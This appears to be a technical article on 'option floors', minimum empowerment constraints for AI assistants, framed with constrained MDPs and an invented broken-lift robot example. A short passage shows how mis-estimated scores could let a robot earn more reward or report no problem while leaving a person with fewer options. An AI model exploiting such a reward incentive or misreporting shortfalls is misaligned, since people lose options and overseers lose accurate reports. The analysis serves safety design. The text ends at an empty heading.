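# What an AI assistant should do when it cannot keep a person's options above a set minimum

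## What is an option floor, and when can no policy meet it?

An option floor is a lower limit on the range of outcomes that a person can bring about while an AI assistant is at work. The assistant might be a household robot or a program that acts on someone's behalf. It does its job in whatever way earns the most reward, as long as the person's options stay at or above the limit. The idea comes from AI safety research that tries to protect what people can do, because guesses about what they want easily go wrong.

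An option floor is a minimum option score. If a person can choose among k outcomes and is certain to get the chosen one, the score is log₂ k bits. Two outcomes give 1 bit, four give 2 bits and sixteen give 4 bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes.

Sometimes nothing the assistant can do will bring the person's options up to the floor's required number of bits, for example after a lift breaks down or an illness gets worse. The instruction to stay above the floor is then impossible to follow, and a designer who wrote only that instruction has not decided what the assistant does next. There seem to be no published experiments on this exact situation. Most of the relevant theory comes from constrained reinforcement learning, which studies systems that learn by trial and error within limits, usually on collisions or energy use.

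### Policies, task reward and constraints

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the assistant observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. This task reward measures how well the assistant does its job, without counting the option floor. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule, possibly randomised, for choosing an action in each state. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

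A constrained MDP has a second total beside the first, with a limit on it. Most authors write the second total as a cost with a budget; Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, mention energy use, risk and missed service targets. A floor points the other way. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the form that suits it: every state and action carries a utility, and the expected discounted utility has to reach a threshold. With the option score in place of the utility, the problem becomes

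maximise R(π) subject to B(π) ≥ f,

where π is the assistant's policy, R(π) is the expected task reward, B(π) is the person's option score under that policy and f is the floor.

### Two ways to score a person's options

The best-known option score is empowerment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the usual definition. Let A be a sequence of the person's actions and S the state in which the world ends up. The mutual information between A and S is the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the end state. Empowerment in state s is the largest value this can take over all ways p of spreading the person's choices:

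E(s) = max over p(A | s) of [ H(S | s) − H(S | A, s) ].

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when many end states are possible. The second is large when chance leaves the end state uncertain even to someone who knows the actions. Subtracting it leaves the variety that the person controls. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable end states within reach. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors. Opening a door too small for the person does not increase empowerment, and neither does opening a second door to the same place.

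The definition leaves several choices open. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) separate potential empowerment, the most control anyone could exert from a state, from effective empowerment, the control that a particular set of behaviours delivers. A floor on potential empowerment can be met even if the person cannot use the options in practice. They also restrict which parts of the world count, because an agent could otherwise gain bits of empowerment by disturbing things that are controllable but meaningless. In a survival game, they left out health and hunger because full control over health would include the skill of lowering it.

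Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count attainable goals instead. A goal, for them, is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. For each goal g they compute C(g), the discounted probability that the person attains it, and then

option score = log₂ of the sum over all goals of C(g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, with a suggested value of 2, so two certain goals are worth more than four that each succeed half the time. If the person can attain any of k goals for sure, the score is log₂ k, which is also the empowerment for k certain outcomes.

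The two scores differ once anything is uncertain, so a floor in bits means little until the designer specifies how the bits are measured. Suppose a person has two buttons, each of which produces its own outcome three times in four and the other button's outcome the rest of the time. Empowerment is then 0.19 bits, while the goal-based score, ignoring discounting, is 0.58 bits with ζ = 1 and 0.17 bits with ζ = 2. With reliable buttons, all three figures are 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove that in a one-off choice, with ζ = 1 and a fully rational person, their score never falls below empowerment, so under those conditions a floor of 4 bits is at least as hard to meet in empowerment as in goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses an earlier version of their score, called ICCEA power, in which a person with very little control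 can score below zero. This can't happen in the 2026 version, because some goal is always already satisfied.

A more important difference for floors is how C(g) is computed. Heitzig and Potham compute it from the assistant's own policy and a model of how the person behaves, mistakes included. The same person in the same flat therefore scores higher with a robot that will fetch whatever they ask for than with one that will ignore requests, because more goals are attainable. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, similarly compute effective empowerment under the policies that the human and the robot actually follow.

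This dependence makes it risky to borrow results from constrained MDPs. In those problems, the constrained total is a sum of fixed amounts, one for each state and action, so the problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved reliably. The option score described above has no such fixed amounts, because the scores change with the assistant's policy. Heitzig and Potham compare this to performative reinforcement learning, in which a policy changes the reward used to optimise it. The standard theory applies cleanly only where a designer can assign a fixed number of bits to each state and action.

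### The broken lift

In an invented example, a robot helps a wheelchair user who lives upstairs in a building where the lift is broken. In each round the robot picks one of three actions. CHORES means doing housework and leaving the hallway as it is. CLEAR means moving the clutter out of the hallway, so that the person can get around the flat unaided, and doing a little less housework. ESCORT means accompanying the person and doing no housework. No action repairs the lift. Once someone else has repaired it, every action yields 2 bits more, as if the working lift added a free choice among four storeys to whatever the person could already do.

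| Action | Task points | Bits while the lift is broken | Bits after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHORES | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| CLEAR | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| ESCORT | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The floor is 4 bits. If the robot chooses at random, the floor applies to the average number of bits. The robot chooses CHORES with probability p, ESCORT with probability q, and CLEAR with probability 1 − p − q.

While the lift is broken, the average is 2 − p + q bits. Its maximum is 3 bits, when the robot always picks ESCORT. The floor is 4 bits, so every mixture falls at least 1 bit short.

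After the repair, the average is 4 − p + q, so the floor holds whenever q is at least p. The robot earns 10p + 8(1 − p − q) points, or 8 + 2p − 8q. When the floor holds, that is at most 8 − 6p, so the robot earns the maximum of 8 points when p and q are both zero. It should therefore pick CLEAR every time. Half CHORES and half ESCORT would also average 4 bits but earn only 5 points.

Averaging bits keeps the arithmetic simple, but the goal-based score would give a different result for a coin toss between CHORES and ESCORT. Suppose the lift is still broken and the two outcomes available under CHORES are among the eight available under ESCORT. Then two goals are always available and six are available half the time. With ζ = 2, the score is log₂(2 + 6 × ¼), or about 1.8 bits, compared with a plain average of 2 bits.

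### Why set a floor instead of maximising options?

Most published work on assistants and human options rewards the assistant for increasing those options. Du and colleagues add empowerment to the ordinary reward, multiplied by a weight that the designer picks. This sum sets no level of empowerment that counts as enough. In the lift example, it ranks the three actions in the same order before and after the repair, because the lift adds the same 2 bits to each. An assistant that maximized only bits would keep choosing ESCORT indefinitely, even after the repair, when the person has sixteen outcomes available with a clear hallway and the housework is piling up.

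More options are not always better for the person either. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that decides how many items to put on a menu. An empowerment maximiser offers as many as it can, but a real person makes more mistakes with a longer menu. In their model, the person picks the intended item out of k with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. Heitzig and Potham's own score, which has a parameter ζ, therefore peaks at a menu of about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, or 19 when β = 3 and ζ = 2.

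They also expect any such metric to miss some aspects of power, and fear that a system that fully maximises it could push those aspects into a bad state. A floor has the advantage of removing the incentive to raise the score further once it is high enough. The drawback is that options above the floor then count for nothing. After the repair, the best policy leaves the person at exactly 4 bits when 5 were available.

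The other drawback is that there may be no policy that meets the floor. Heitzig and Potham mention in passing that a designer could require that long-term human power, aggregated over everyone affected, never decrease or never fall below its starting value. They add that this "might however lead to an infeasible problem", and study maximising policies instead.

### What makes a floor infeasible

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the feasible policy space as the set of policies that satisfy the constraint, and the optimal policy as the best one in that set. If the set is empty, there is no optimal policy. The best attainable level is the highest option score that any available policy can secure for the person. An option floor f is infeasible when that level is below f. While the lift is broken, the best attainable level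 is 3 bits and f is 4 bits, so no policy can meet the floor.

Many algorithms assume that some policy can meet the floor. *LOCU* (2026), a method for learning under several constraints at once, relies on the Slater condition and describes it as standard. In its usual form, the condition requires some policy to satisfy every limit with room to spare. The repaired lift example meets the condition, since ESCORT yields 5 bits against a floor of 4. A floor of exactly 5 bits would be feasible but would fail the condition, because it would leave no room to spare.

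An assistant may miss the floor even when another policy could meet it. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call a state infeasible if no policy satisfies the constraint from there, and call a policy infeasible in a state if that policy fails from there. In their emergency braking task, a controller trained for 50 steps failed where one trained for 10,000 steps succeeded. Similarly, a robot that picks CHORES after the repair leaves the person at 3 bits when 4 were available. Telling an infeasible state from an infeasible policy requires a test, which the next section covers.

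When the floor really is infeasible, the most obvious cause is an outside shock, like the lift. A rule that options must never decrease is especially vulnerable to shocks because it fails at the first loss the assistant can't make up for, however many options remain.

The person's own abilities can also decline, and then the best attainable level may fall while the flat stays the same. In the menu model, with ζ = 2 and β = 5, the best menu scores about 5.2 bits, above a floor of 4. If β falls to 3, the best menu scores about 2.4 bits and adding items only lowers the score, so no menu of any length meets the floor. Empowerment would not change, because it is calculated as if the person makes perfect use of the available actions. It would fall only if the person lost actions altogether.

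The person may also already be below the floor when the assistant arrives. Tercan and Ozay describe the set of starting conditions from which some policy can reach the threshold. No policy can meet the constraint from a start outside that set. If the floor must hold in every state, no policy can meet it when the person starts below it for even one step, even if they would recover quickly.

Designers can cause the problem themselves by setting f too high, and even a small positive f can be too high. In Heitzig and Potham's model, every course of events ends in some final state. If goals are single states, a person in a final state has exactly one goal satisfied and can attain no others, so their options measure 0 bits. No policy in that model can therefore meet a positive floor that also covers final states. A floor has to allow for people using up options as they choose among them.

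The last cause is the assistant's own past actions. If a robot threw out a folding ramp in March and the lift fails in June, it may have no action left that meets the floor. Wachi and colleagues note that conventional algorithms assume every state can be reached from every other, and that this assumption fails in practice because an agent cannot recover by itself after a catastrophic action. The damage can be done before any violation is visible. In the braking task of Yang and colleagues, a car that has not yet hit anything and is braking as hard as it can can already be too fast and too close to avoid a collision. An option floor can fail in the same delayed way, since the missing ramp makes no difference while the lift works.

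### In every state, or on average

Whether any policy can meet a floor also depends on how the designer states it. Wachi and colleagues list seven common ways to write a safety constraint. For an option floor, the main choice is between a limit that must hold in every state and a limit on a discounted average.

A person's average options over time can meet a floor even while their current options fall below it. Suppose the lift will work again after n rounds and the robot picks ESCORT throughout. The person has 3 bits until the repair and 5 afterwards, so the discounted average is 3 + 2γ^n. With γ = 0.9, this stays above 4 when n is 6 or less. A floor of 4 bits on the average is then feasible, although for up to six rounds the person has only 3 bits and no policy could reach 4.

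Averages over chance hide bad outcomes just as much. Suppose instead that the lift works from the start and keeps working with probability w, and otherwise never works. The best expected score is 3 + 2w, which meets the floor once w reaches one half. In a large housing association, half of the residents could be without a lift and a floor on the expected score would still be met.

Gan and Mandal warn about both effects and propose a rule in between. They require the expected discounted total from each moment onward to stay within a limit, after every history the policy can reach. A robot that enters a narrow passage near people must still have an acceptable future risk from that point, whatever its risk was when it set out. For the lift, this stricter rule forbids averaging over residents, because someone who starts with a permanently broken lift has an onward average of at most 3 bits. It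 still permits the six-round wait, because the average from each of those rounds onward is above 4.

Under their rule, a policy may also need to take past states into account. In an ordinary constrained MDP, policies that look only at the current state are good enough. Gan and Mandal give an example in which two starting states lead to the same third state, where the only rewarding action has a cost that is allowed from the second start but not from the first. A policy that ignores history must always decline the action and earns nothing, while one that remembers the start can take it half the time. A designer who considers only policies without memory may therefore underestimate what the assistant can do.

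The lift example uses the strict reading over time: the robot must meet the floor in each round separately, averaging only over its random choice within that round. If the floor also had to hold for every draw, the robot could not use CHORES after the repair, even in a mixture, and CLEAR would remain the best choice. Before the repair, all three actions fail to meet the floor, whether it applies to the average or to every draw.

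## How can the assistant tell that the floor is out of reach?

The most direct test is for the designer to ignore the housework, find the policy that gives the person the highest option score, B*, and compare B* with the floor, f. If B* is below f, the floor is out of reach and would have to be lowered by at least f − B*. With the lift broken, the best policy is ESCORT, which reaches 3 of the required 4 bits, so the floor would have to be lowered by at least 1 bit.

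### The linear program behind the test

If the designer knows all the probabilities and can assign a fixed number of bits to each state and action, the test is a linear program even for decisions over many rounds. The unknowns are the entries of an occupancy measure d(s,a), the discounted share of time that the assistant spends in state s taking action a. These shares cannot be negative, and in every state s they have to balance:

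Σ_a d(s,a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′,a′) d(s′,a′).

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the probability of moving there from s′ after action a′. The left side is the time spent in s, and the right side is the sum of starts and arrivals there. Every policy produces shares that balance the two sides, and any shares that do so can be turned into a policy by dividing d(s,a) by the total for state s. The person's average option score is the sum of b(s,a)d(s,a), where b(s,a) stands for the bits, and the test maximises that sum.

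Suppose someone repairs the lift with probability r in each round, and the floor of 4 bits applies to the discounted average with γ = 0.9. No action affects the repair, so the share of time x with a broken lift is the same under every policy: x = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − r)x. With r = 0.1, x is about 0.53. Constant escorting then averages 3x + 5(1 − x), or 3.95 bits, so the floor is just out of reach. It comes within reach at r = 1/9, or about 11%. The verdict therefore depends on whether the designer puts the chance of repair at 10% or 12%.

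### Operator splitting

Linear programs get slow as the number of states grows, and a solver that finds the constraints incompatible may return no usable policy. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose a method that addresses both problems. Let D be the set of occupancy measures that satisfy the balance equations, and C the set of points that satisfy the constraints, whether or not any policy produces them. The problem is feasible if D and C overlap. The method handles them separately and keeps a running record w:

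1. Solve the task within D, ignoring the constraints but paying a penalty for distance from w. Call the result d.
2. Find the point in C nearest to 2d − w. Call it z.
3. Add z − d to w, and repeat.

When D and C overlap, d and z both converge to the best policy that satisfies the constraints. (The proof needs a mild condition, which a feasible linear floor meets.) When they don't overlap, z can never equal d, so w keeps moving. But its step converges, and d − z converges to the minimal displacement vector v, the shortest shift of C that makes it touch D. This vector is nonzero exactly when the problem is infeasible.

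In one round with the broken lift, d lists the probabilities of CHORES, CLEAR and ESCORT, and C contains every triple with d₁ + 2d₂ + 3d₃ ≥ 4. The closest pair is d = (0, 0, 1) and z = (1/14, 2/14, 17/14). The point z would deliver exactly 4 bits, but its entries add up to 1.43, and probabilities must add up to 1. In the long run, each iteration adds 1/14 to the CHORES entry of w, 2/14 to CLEAR and 3/14 to ESCORT. Because the first step pulls d towards w, the growing lead of the ESCORT entry eventually outweighs the task points. From then on, d stays at (0, 0, 1) while w grows without limit.

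Grontas and colleagues flag infeasibility when no entry of d changes by more than 10⁻⁶ while d still breaks a constraint by more than 10⁻⁴ times one plus the size of that constraint's limit. For a floor of 4 bits, the second tolerance is 0.0005 bits. They track d rather than wait for the step in w to settle on a nonzero vector, because that step can stagnate for a number of iterations before it converges. The flag doesn't prove that the floor is out of reach, since d could be moving very slowly. For a single floor, the direct test can check the flag.

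The method is much faster than the commercial solver Gurobi on big problems. On random MDPs with 5,000 states, ten actions and dense transitions, it took about 11 seconds, while Gurobi took about 757 seconds to reach a slightly better result.

Grontas and colleagues also ran the method on a 25 by 25 grid with 45 obstacles. The grid contains no person and no option score, so this test only shows how the method behaves when constraints conflict. An agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the bottom right. On one move in twenty, it lands in a random neighbouring cell. One constraint limits the discounted share of time the agent spends on obstacles. The other limits the share of time it spends away from the destination. That share is 1 for an agent that never arrives and 0.396 for one that ignores the obstacles.

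With limits of 0.0002 on obstacles and 0.9 on travel, the problem was feasible and the agent took a longer, safer route. Tightening the obstacle limit to 0.00002 made it infeasible. The resulting policy avoided obstacles and made for the destination only if the agent happened to end up near it. Also cutting the travel limit to 0.6 produced a policy that seemed to choose at random between reaching the destination by a route that was not safe enough and wandering around a part of the grid without obstacles.

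I̶t would be hard to defend that last policy to anyone affected by it.

 

The compromise weighs the two limits by geometry, and nobody chose the weighting. The distance from a point to a limit is the excess divided by the length of that limit's constraint vector. The travel limit counts 624 cells and the obstacle limit only 45, so the same excess puts the obstacle limit about 3.7 times as far away.

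### Why a single floor is simpler

A single linear floor involves no trade-off. Let C be the set of points d with b·d ≥ f, where b·d is the sum of b(s,a)d(s,a). If d falls short, its distance from C is (f − b·d)/‖b‖, where ‖b‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of b. Because ‖b‖ is the same for every policy, the policy nearest to C also has the smallest shortfall.

The task reward then breaks ties. The vector v points in the direction of −b and has length (f − B*)/‖b‖, so shifting C by v turns the requirement b·d ≥ f into b·d ≥ B*. Grontas and colleagues prove that when C has flat sides, as it does here, d converges to the policy with the best task reward in the shifted problem. (They print the shifted set as C − v, but it has to be C + v because v is the limit of d − z.) In the lift example, only ESCORT reaches 3 bits. If the robot could also fold laundry while escorting,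 without reducing the person's bits, it would.

Grontas and colleagues name the need for perfect knowledge of the MDP as the main limitation of their method. Their proofs also require C to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two points in C is also in C, and a floor on an option score can break this requirement. Suppose a person has two buttons, and a robot can wire either one to the heating and the other to the light. Either wiring gives the person 1 bit of empowerment. If the robot secretly tosses a coin before each press to choose the wiring, each button is equally likely to work the heating or the light, and the person has 0 bits. So two policies can each meet a floor of 1 bit while their mixture fails it. The direct test still works here, and in a one-off choice the designer only has to check unmixed actions, because secret mixing never raises empowerment above that of the best action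 in the mixture.

### When a low score proves nothing

A single policy that meets the floor proves that the floor is feasible, but proving it infeasible requires ruling out every policy. A failed training run cannot do that, as the under-trained braking controller showed. The score of the best policy found so far is only a lower bound on B*.

To show that no policy can reach the floor, a designer needs an upper limit on the empowerment any policy can achieve. For small problems with known probabilities, Du and colleagues point to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which calculates empowerment directly but does not scale to large state spaces or long horizons. Other problems need a learned estimate of empowerment, and it matters whether that estimate is too high or too low.

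Many estimators underestimate the mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow. A common one trains a decoder to guess the person's action from the states before and after it. The estimate is H(A | s) + E[log q(a | s′,s)], where q is the probability that the decoder gives to the action actually taken. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that the true mutual information equals this estimate plus the average divergence between q and the correct probabilities, which is never negative. A poorly trained decoder can therefore make the floor seem out of reach when it isn't.

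Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, compared a variational bound on empowerment with exact empowerment in a world of two rooms. The correlation was 1.00 and R² was 0.90, which together suggest that the estimate ranked places correctly but was somewhat off in its values. They point out that only the location of the maximum matters for choosing actions. Whether a person is above a floor also depends on the value itself.

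InfoNCE, another lower bound, trains a network to pick the true match out of N candidates. The estimate is log N minus the training loss, and as *MInCo* (2025) explains, it gets tighter as N grows. The loss is never negative, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N bits. With eight candidates the limit is 3 bits, so a 4-bit floor would look infeasible whether or not the building had a lift.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that without assumptions about the distribution, no high-confidence lower bound from N samples can exceed about 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). This limit hardly matters for a floor of 4 bits, because 50 samples already allow a bound of up to 18 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take at least 9 × 10¹³ samples.

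Not every estimator errs on the low side:

- MINE trains a network T and computes E[T] over real pairs of actions and outcomes, minus log E[e^T] over shuffled pairs. With unlimited data this is a lower bound. With limited data, McAllester and Stratos show that rare, unseen pairs can dominate the second term, so the estimate can come out far too high. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the shuffling must stay within the person's current state, or the result is not empowerment at all.
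- McAllester and Stratos propose subtracting one entropy estimate from another. Each estimate is an upper bound, so the difference can err either way.
- The contrastive method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* can be off by an additive constant. That is harmless for maximising, but an offset of 1 bit either way can reverse the verdict on a floor. Because the method estimates effective empowerment, a low value may also only mean that the assistant's present policy is poor.
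- Du and colleagues count distinct end states in 1,000 sampled trajectories. The count misses rare end states and includes ones that chance produced. Their faster substitute, the variance of end states, isn't measured in bits and cannot be compared with a floor in bits.
- *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses an approximate upper bound, under certain assumptions, on the empowerment of a text completion. There a low value is informative and a high one is not.

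A different weakness of the goal-based score is that more samples do not correct a wrong model of the person's behaviour. In Heitzig and Potham's menu example with ζ = 2, the best menu scores 3.8 bits if the person's reliability β is 4.0, and 4.1 bits if it is 4.2. A small error in β therefore decides whether a floor of 4 bits counts as feasible.

### False alarms and missed ones

Suppose someone has repaired the lift, but the robot's estimates are 2 bits too low. ESCORT appears to give 3 bits instead of 5, so the robot concludes that it can't reach the floor of 4. If a designer responds by lowering the true floor to 3 bits, the robot can choose CHORES. The person then has 3 bits instead of the 4 that CLEAR would give, which is half as many outcomes, and the robot earns 10 points instead of 8. Because a false alarm can increase the robot's reward, it seems unwise to let task reward influence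 the test.

Suppose the lift is still broken and the estimates are 2 bits too high. CLEAR appears to give 4 bits, so the robot chooses it and reports no problem. The person is left with 2 bits instead of the 3 that ESCORT would have given, and nobody calls the repair company. If the robot instead measures the shortfall correctly but never concludes that the floor is infeasible, its learning algorithm keeps trying to reach the floor, and a penalty that keeps rising may be the only warning.

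Whether a false alarm is worse than a missed one depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only prompts someone to check, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. If it automatically lowers the floor, a false alarm may take away options from the person the assistant is helping for no reason, so the alarm should require stronger evidence.

### Margins and repeated tests

Comparing an estimate with the floor once does not account for noise in the estimate, and repeating the comparison makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one.

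*Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that allows constant checking. Each trial of an action returns a noisy score. The test tries the action that could plausibly be best and keeps a running total of how far the scores fall above or below the threshold. It stops when the total leaves a band around zero. A positive total means the threshold can be met, and a negative total means it can't. The band widens over time so that the chance of ever stopping with the wrong answer stays below a chosen δ.

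The number of trials needed depends on the margin Γ, the best attainable level minus the threshold. The expected number grows roughly as d²/Γ² at most, where d is now the number of dimensions that describe an action, so halving the margin can quadruple the trials. Showing that the floor is out of reach also tends to take more trials than showing that it is within reach, because every action has to be ruled out. With noise of 1 bit and δ = 5%, the lower limits that Gangrade and colleagues cite come to about 6 trials for the repaired lift and 8 for the broken one. If the robot had 100 actions that each fell 1 bit short, the lower limit would be about 600 trials.

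Learning a policy that never breaks the limit is sensitive in the same way. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) needs a number of training episodes that grows as 1/ζ², where ζ is the room to spare under the safest policy. If at most 5 bits are attainable, raising the floor from 4 to 4.9 bits would multiply that number by 100. If small violations are allowed, the number no longer depends on ζ.

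A designer can therefore give the test three possible results. The floor is reachable if the lower confidence limit on B* is at or above f, and out of reach if the upper limit is below f. Otherwise the test is undecided, and the assistant needs more data or needs the person to say which arrangements would be acceptable. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) supports using an upper limit before declaring failure. It shows that when the constraints are estimated optimistically, a problem that is feasible with some room to spare looks feasible in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

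These guarantees cover only random noise around the true score, not an estimator that always reads low. Repeating a biased test makes the wrong answer look more certain. Before relying on the margins, a designer should try the estimator in situations with a known score, such as a person whose buttons do nothing (0 bits) or one with sixteen reliable choices (4 bits). The guarantees also assume that the world stays the same during the test. If someone repairs the lift, the earlier measurements no longer apply and the assistant has to start again.

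## What happens when the penalty for missing the floor keeps rising?

Most algorithms for constrained problems don't test whether any policy can meet the floor. They penalize the assistant for each bit by which the person falls short, and raise the penalty per bit for as long as the shortfall lasts. If some policy meets the floor with room to spare, the penalty eventually gets high enough to enforce the floor. If no policy meets it, the penalty keeps rising, and the assistant's behavior comes to depend on step sizes and caps that the designer probably chose for other reasons.

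### The price and how it moves

The price is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, in task points per bit. With R(π) for the task reward, B(π) for the option score and f for the floor, the assistant maximises the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = R(π) + λ(B(π) − f).

This stands in for the floor because, for a fixed policy, the smallest value of L over all non-negative λ depends on whether the policy meets the floor. If it does, the second term cannot be negative, so the smallest value is R(π), at λ = 0. If the policy misses the floor, L falls without limit as λ grows. The policy for which this smallest value is highest therefore solves the original problem, provided that some policy meets the floor.

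Algorithms reverse the order. For each λ they find D(λ), the highest L that any policy achieves, and then look for the λ that makes D smallest. If π_k is the best policy at the current price λ_k, the slope of D there is B(π_k) − f, so D falls when λ moves by a multiple of the shortfall:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η(f − B(π_k))).

Here η is the step size. This method is usually called dual ascent. Primal-dual methods use the same update, but they improve the policy only slightly between penalty changes instead of solving for the best policy each time. *CSPO* (2026) describes that scheme as canonical and as the basis of PPO-Lag, a common baseline in safe reinforcement learning. According to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), it is also standard for training language models on human feedback under constraints.

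### Why the multiplier never settles

Suppose every policy misses the floor by at least d bits, with d > 0. Whichever policy the algorithm picks, f − B(π_k) is at least d, so each update adds at least ηd. After K updates,

λ_K ≥ λ_0 + Kηd,

which passes any limit. Step sizes that shrink over time don't prevent this if they add up to infinity, as convergence proofs usually require.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, state the same result for individual states, saying that the multiplier goes to infinity wherever no policy can satisfy the constraint. Their proof shows only that every increment is positive, which doesn't guarantee an infinite sum. Increments of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, for example, add up to less than 1.65. This gap in the proof matters for neural policies that give every action some probability. If the lift works and the floor is exactly 5 bits, such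 a policy always falls short, because reaching 5 requires always choosing ESCORT. But the shortfall can be arbitrarily small, so there is no fixed positive d that it always exceeds.

What does the assistant do once λ is very large? Take a finite list of policies and let B* be the best attainable level. Among the policies that reach B*, let R* be the highest task reward. A policy π with a lower option score loses to that one as soon as

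λ > (R(π) − R*) / (B* − B(π)).

The list of policies is finite, so some λ exceeds all these ratios. Above that λ, the assistant picks a policy with the highest option score. Policies with the same option score incur the same penalty, so task reward decides between them. For ordinary finite MDPs with a fixed number of bits for each state and action, listing the deterministic policies is enough, because one of them is always optimal for a given λ.

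While the lift is broken, the ratio is 5 for CHORES and 8 for CLEAR, so the robot picks ESCORT once the multiplier exceeds 8. It switches from CHORES to CLEAR earlier, once the multiplier exceeds 2, because CLEAR scores 2 points less than CHORES but provides 1 more bit. With a step size of 1 and a multiplier that starts at 0, the first rounds go as follows.

| Round | Multiplier | Action | Bits | Shortfall |
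|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | CHORES | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | CLEAR | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | CLEAR | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | CLEAR | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | ESCORT | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | ESCORT | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 11 | ESCORT | 3 | 1 |

After that the multiplier rises by 1 per round while the lift stays broken. This default does at least give the person the best attainable level of options. But nobody decided that the robot should put options ahead of all housework, as it now does, or was told that the floor can't be reached.

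The robot can use this calculation to detect that no policy meets the floor. For a policy that meets the floor, λ(B(π) − f) is never negative, so R(π) ≤ L(π, λ) ≤ D(λ). D(λ) is therefore an upper limit on the task reward of every such policy. In round 3, with λ = 5, the three actions have Lagrangian values of −5, −2 and −5, so D is −2. A policy that met the floor would have to earn at most −2 points, but the worst action earns 0, so no such policy exists. The robot could report this two rounds before it first picks ESCORT. A high multiplier on its own proves much less, because the multiplier must also be high when the floor can be met only by giving up a lot of task reward.

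### What a cap decides

Many implementations limit the multiplier. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) keep it between 0 and λ_max in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, an early and influential version of the method. They prove that training converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint, assuming that every local minimum of the constraint's cost satisfies it. Their robots had to keep average motor torque below 25%, and the six trained robots ended between 15.2% and 26.7%. A robot can always meet that limit by applying no torque, but a robot in a building with a broken lift has no comparable way to meet the floor. The smallest possible shortfall is 1 bit, so the assumption fails, and training can converge with the multiplier at its cap and the floor still unmet.

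With a cap of 5 in the lift example, the multiplier rises from 0 to 3 to 5 and stays there. The robot settles on CLEAR, which leaves the person at 2 bits when 3 were attainable. ESCORT would add a bit but lose 8 points, and under the cap a bit is worth at most 5. A designer who set λ_max = 5 to keep the numbers manageable has also limited how much housework the robot will give up to preserve the person's options.

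*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed policy, the exact optimal multiplier is 0 when the policy is within the limit and the cap, λ_max, when it is over. If the floor is unreachable, every policy is over the limit, so the optimal multiplier is always λ_max.

Yu and colleagues' bound on the remaining violation assumes that some safe policy satisfies the constraint with a margin of σ. In that bound, the cap no longer adds to the violation once it is at least Δ/σ, where Δ is an upper limit on the reward that the safe policy gives up. With the lift repaired, ESCORT has a margin of 1 bit and gives up at most 10 points, so a cap of 10 is enough (ignoring the bonus for randomness that Yu and colleagues add to the reward). Raising the floor to 4.9 bits cuts the margin to 0.1 bits, and the cap that is enough rises to 100.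 *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) uses a cap of 4H/Ξ, where H is the number of steps in an episode and Ξ is the same kind of margin. When the floor is out of reach, no policy has a margin, so neither formula gives a cap.

A penalty that the designer fixes in advance has the same problem. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a penalty reproduces the constrained solution if it is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. When the floor is unreachable, D has no minimum, so there is no finite optimal multiplier to compare the penalty with. In the broken-lift example, D equals −λ above λ = 8, so it keeps falling as λ rises.

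A weaker guarantee still holds if the robot picks the best policy at a cap of λ_max. The person ends up at most Δ/λ_max bits below the best attainable level, where Δ is now how many more task points the robot earns than under the best option-maximising policy. For the cap of 5, the loss can be at most 8/5, or 1.6 bits, and the actual loss is 1 bit. Raising the cap shrinks the loss, but the multiplier then takes longer to come down.

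### Why the robot keeps escorting after the repair

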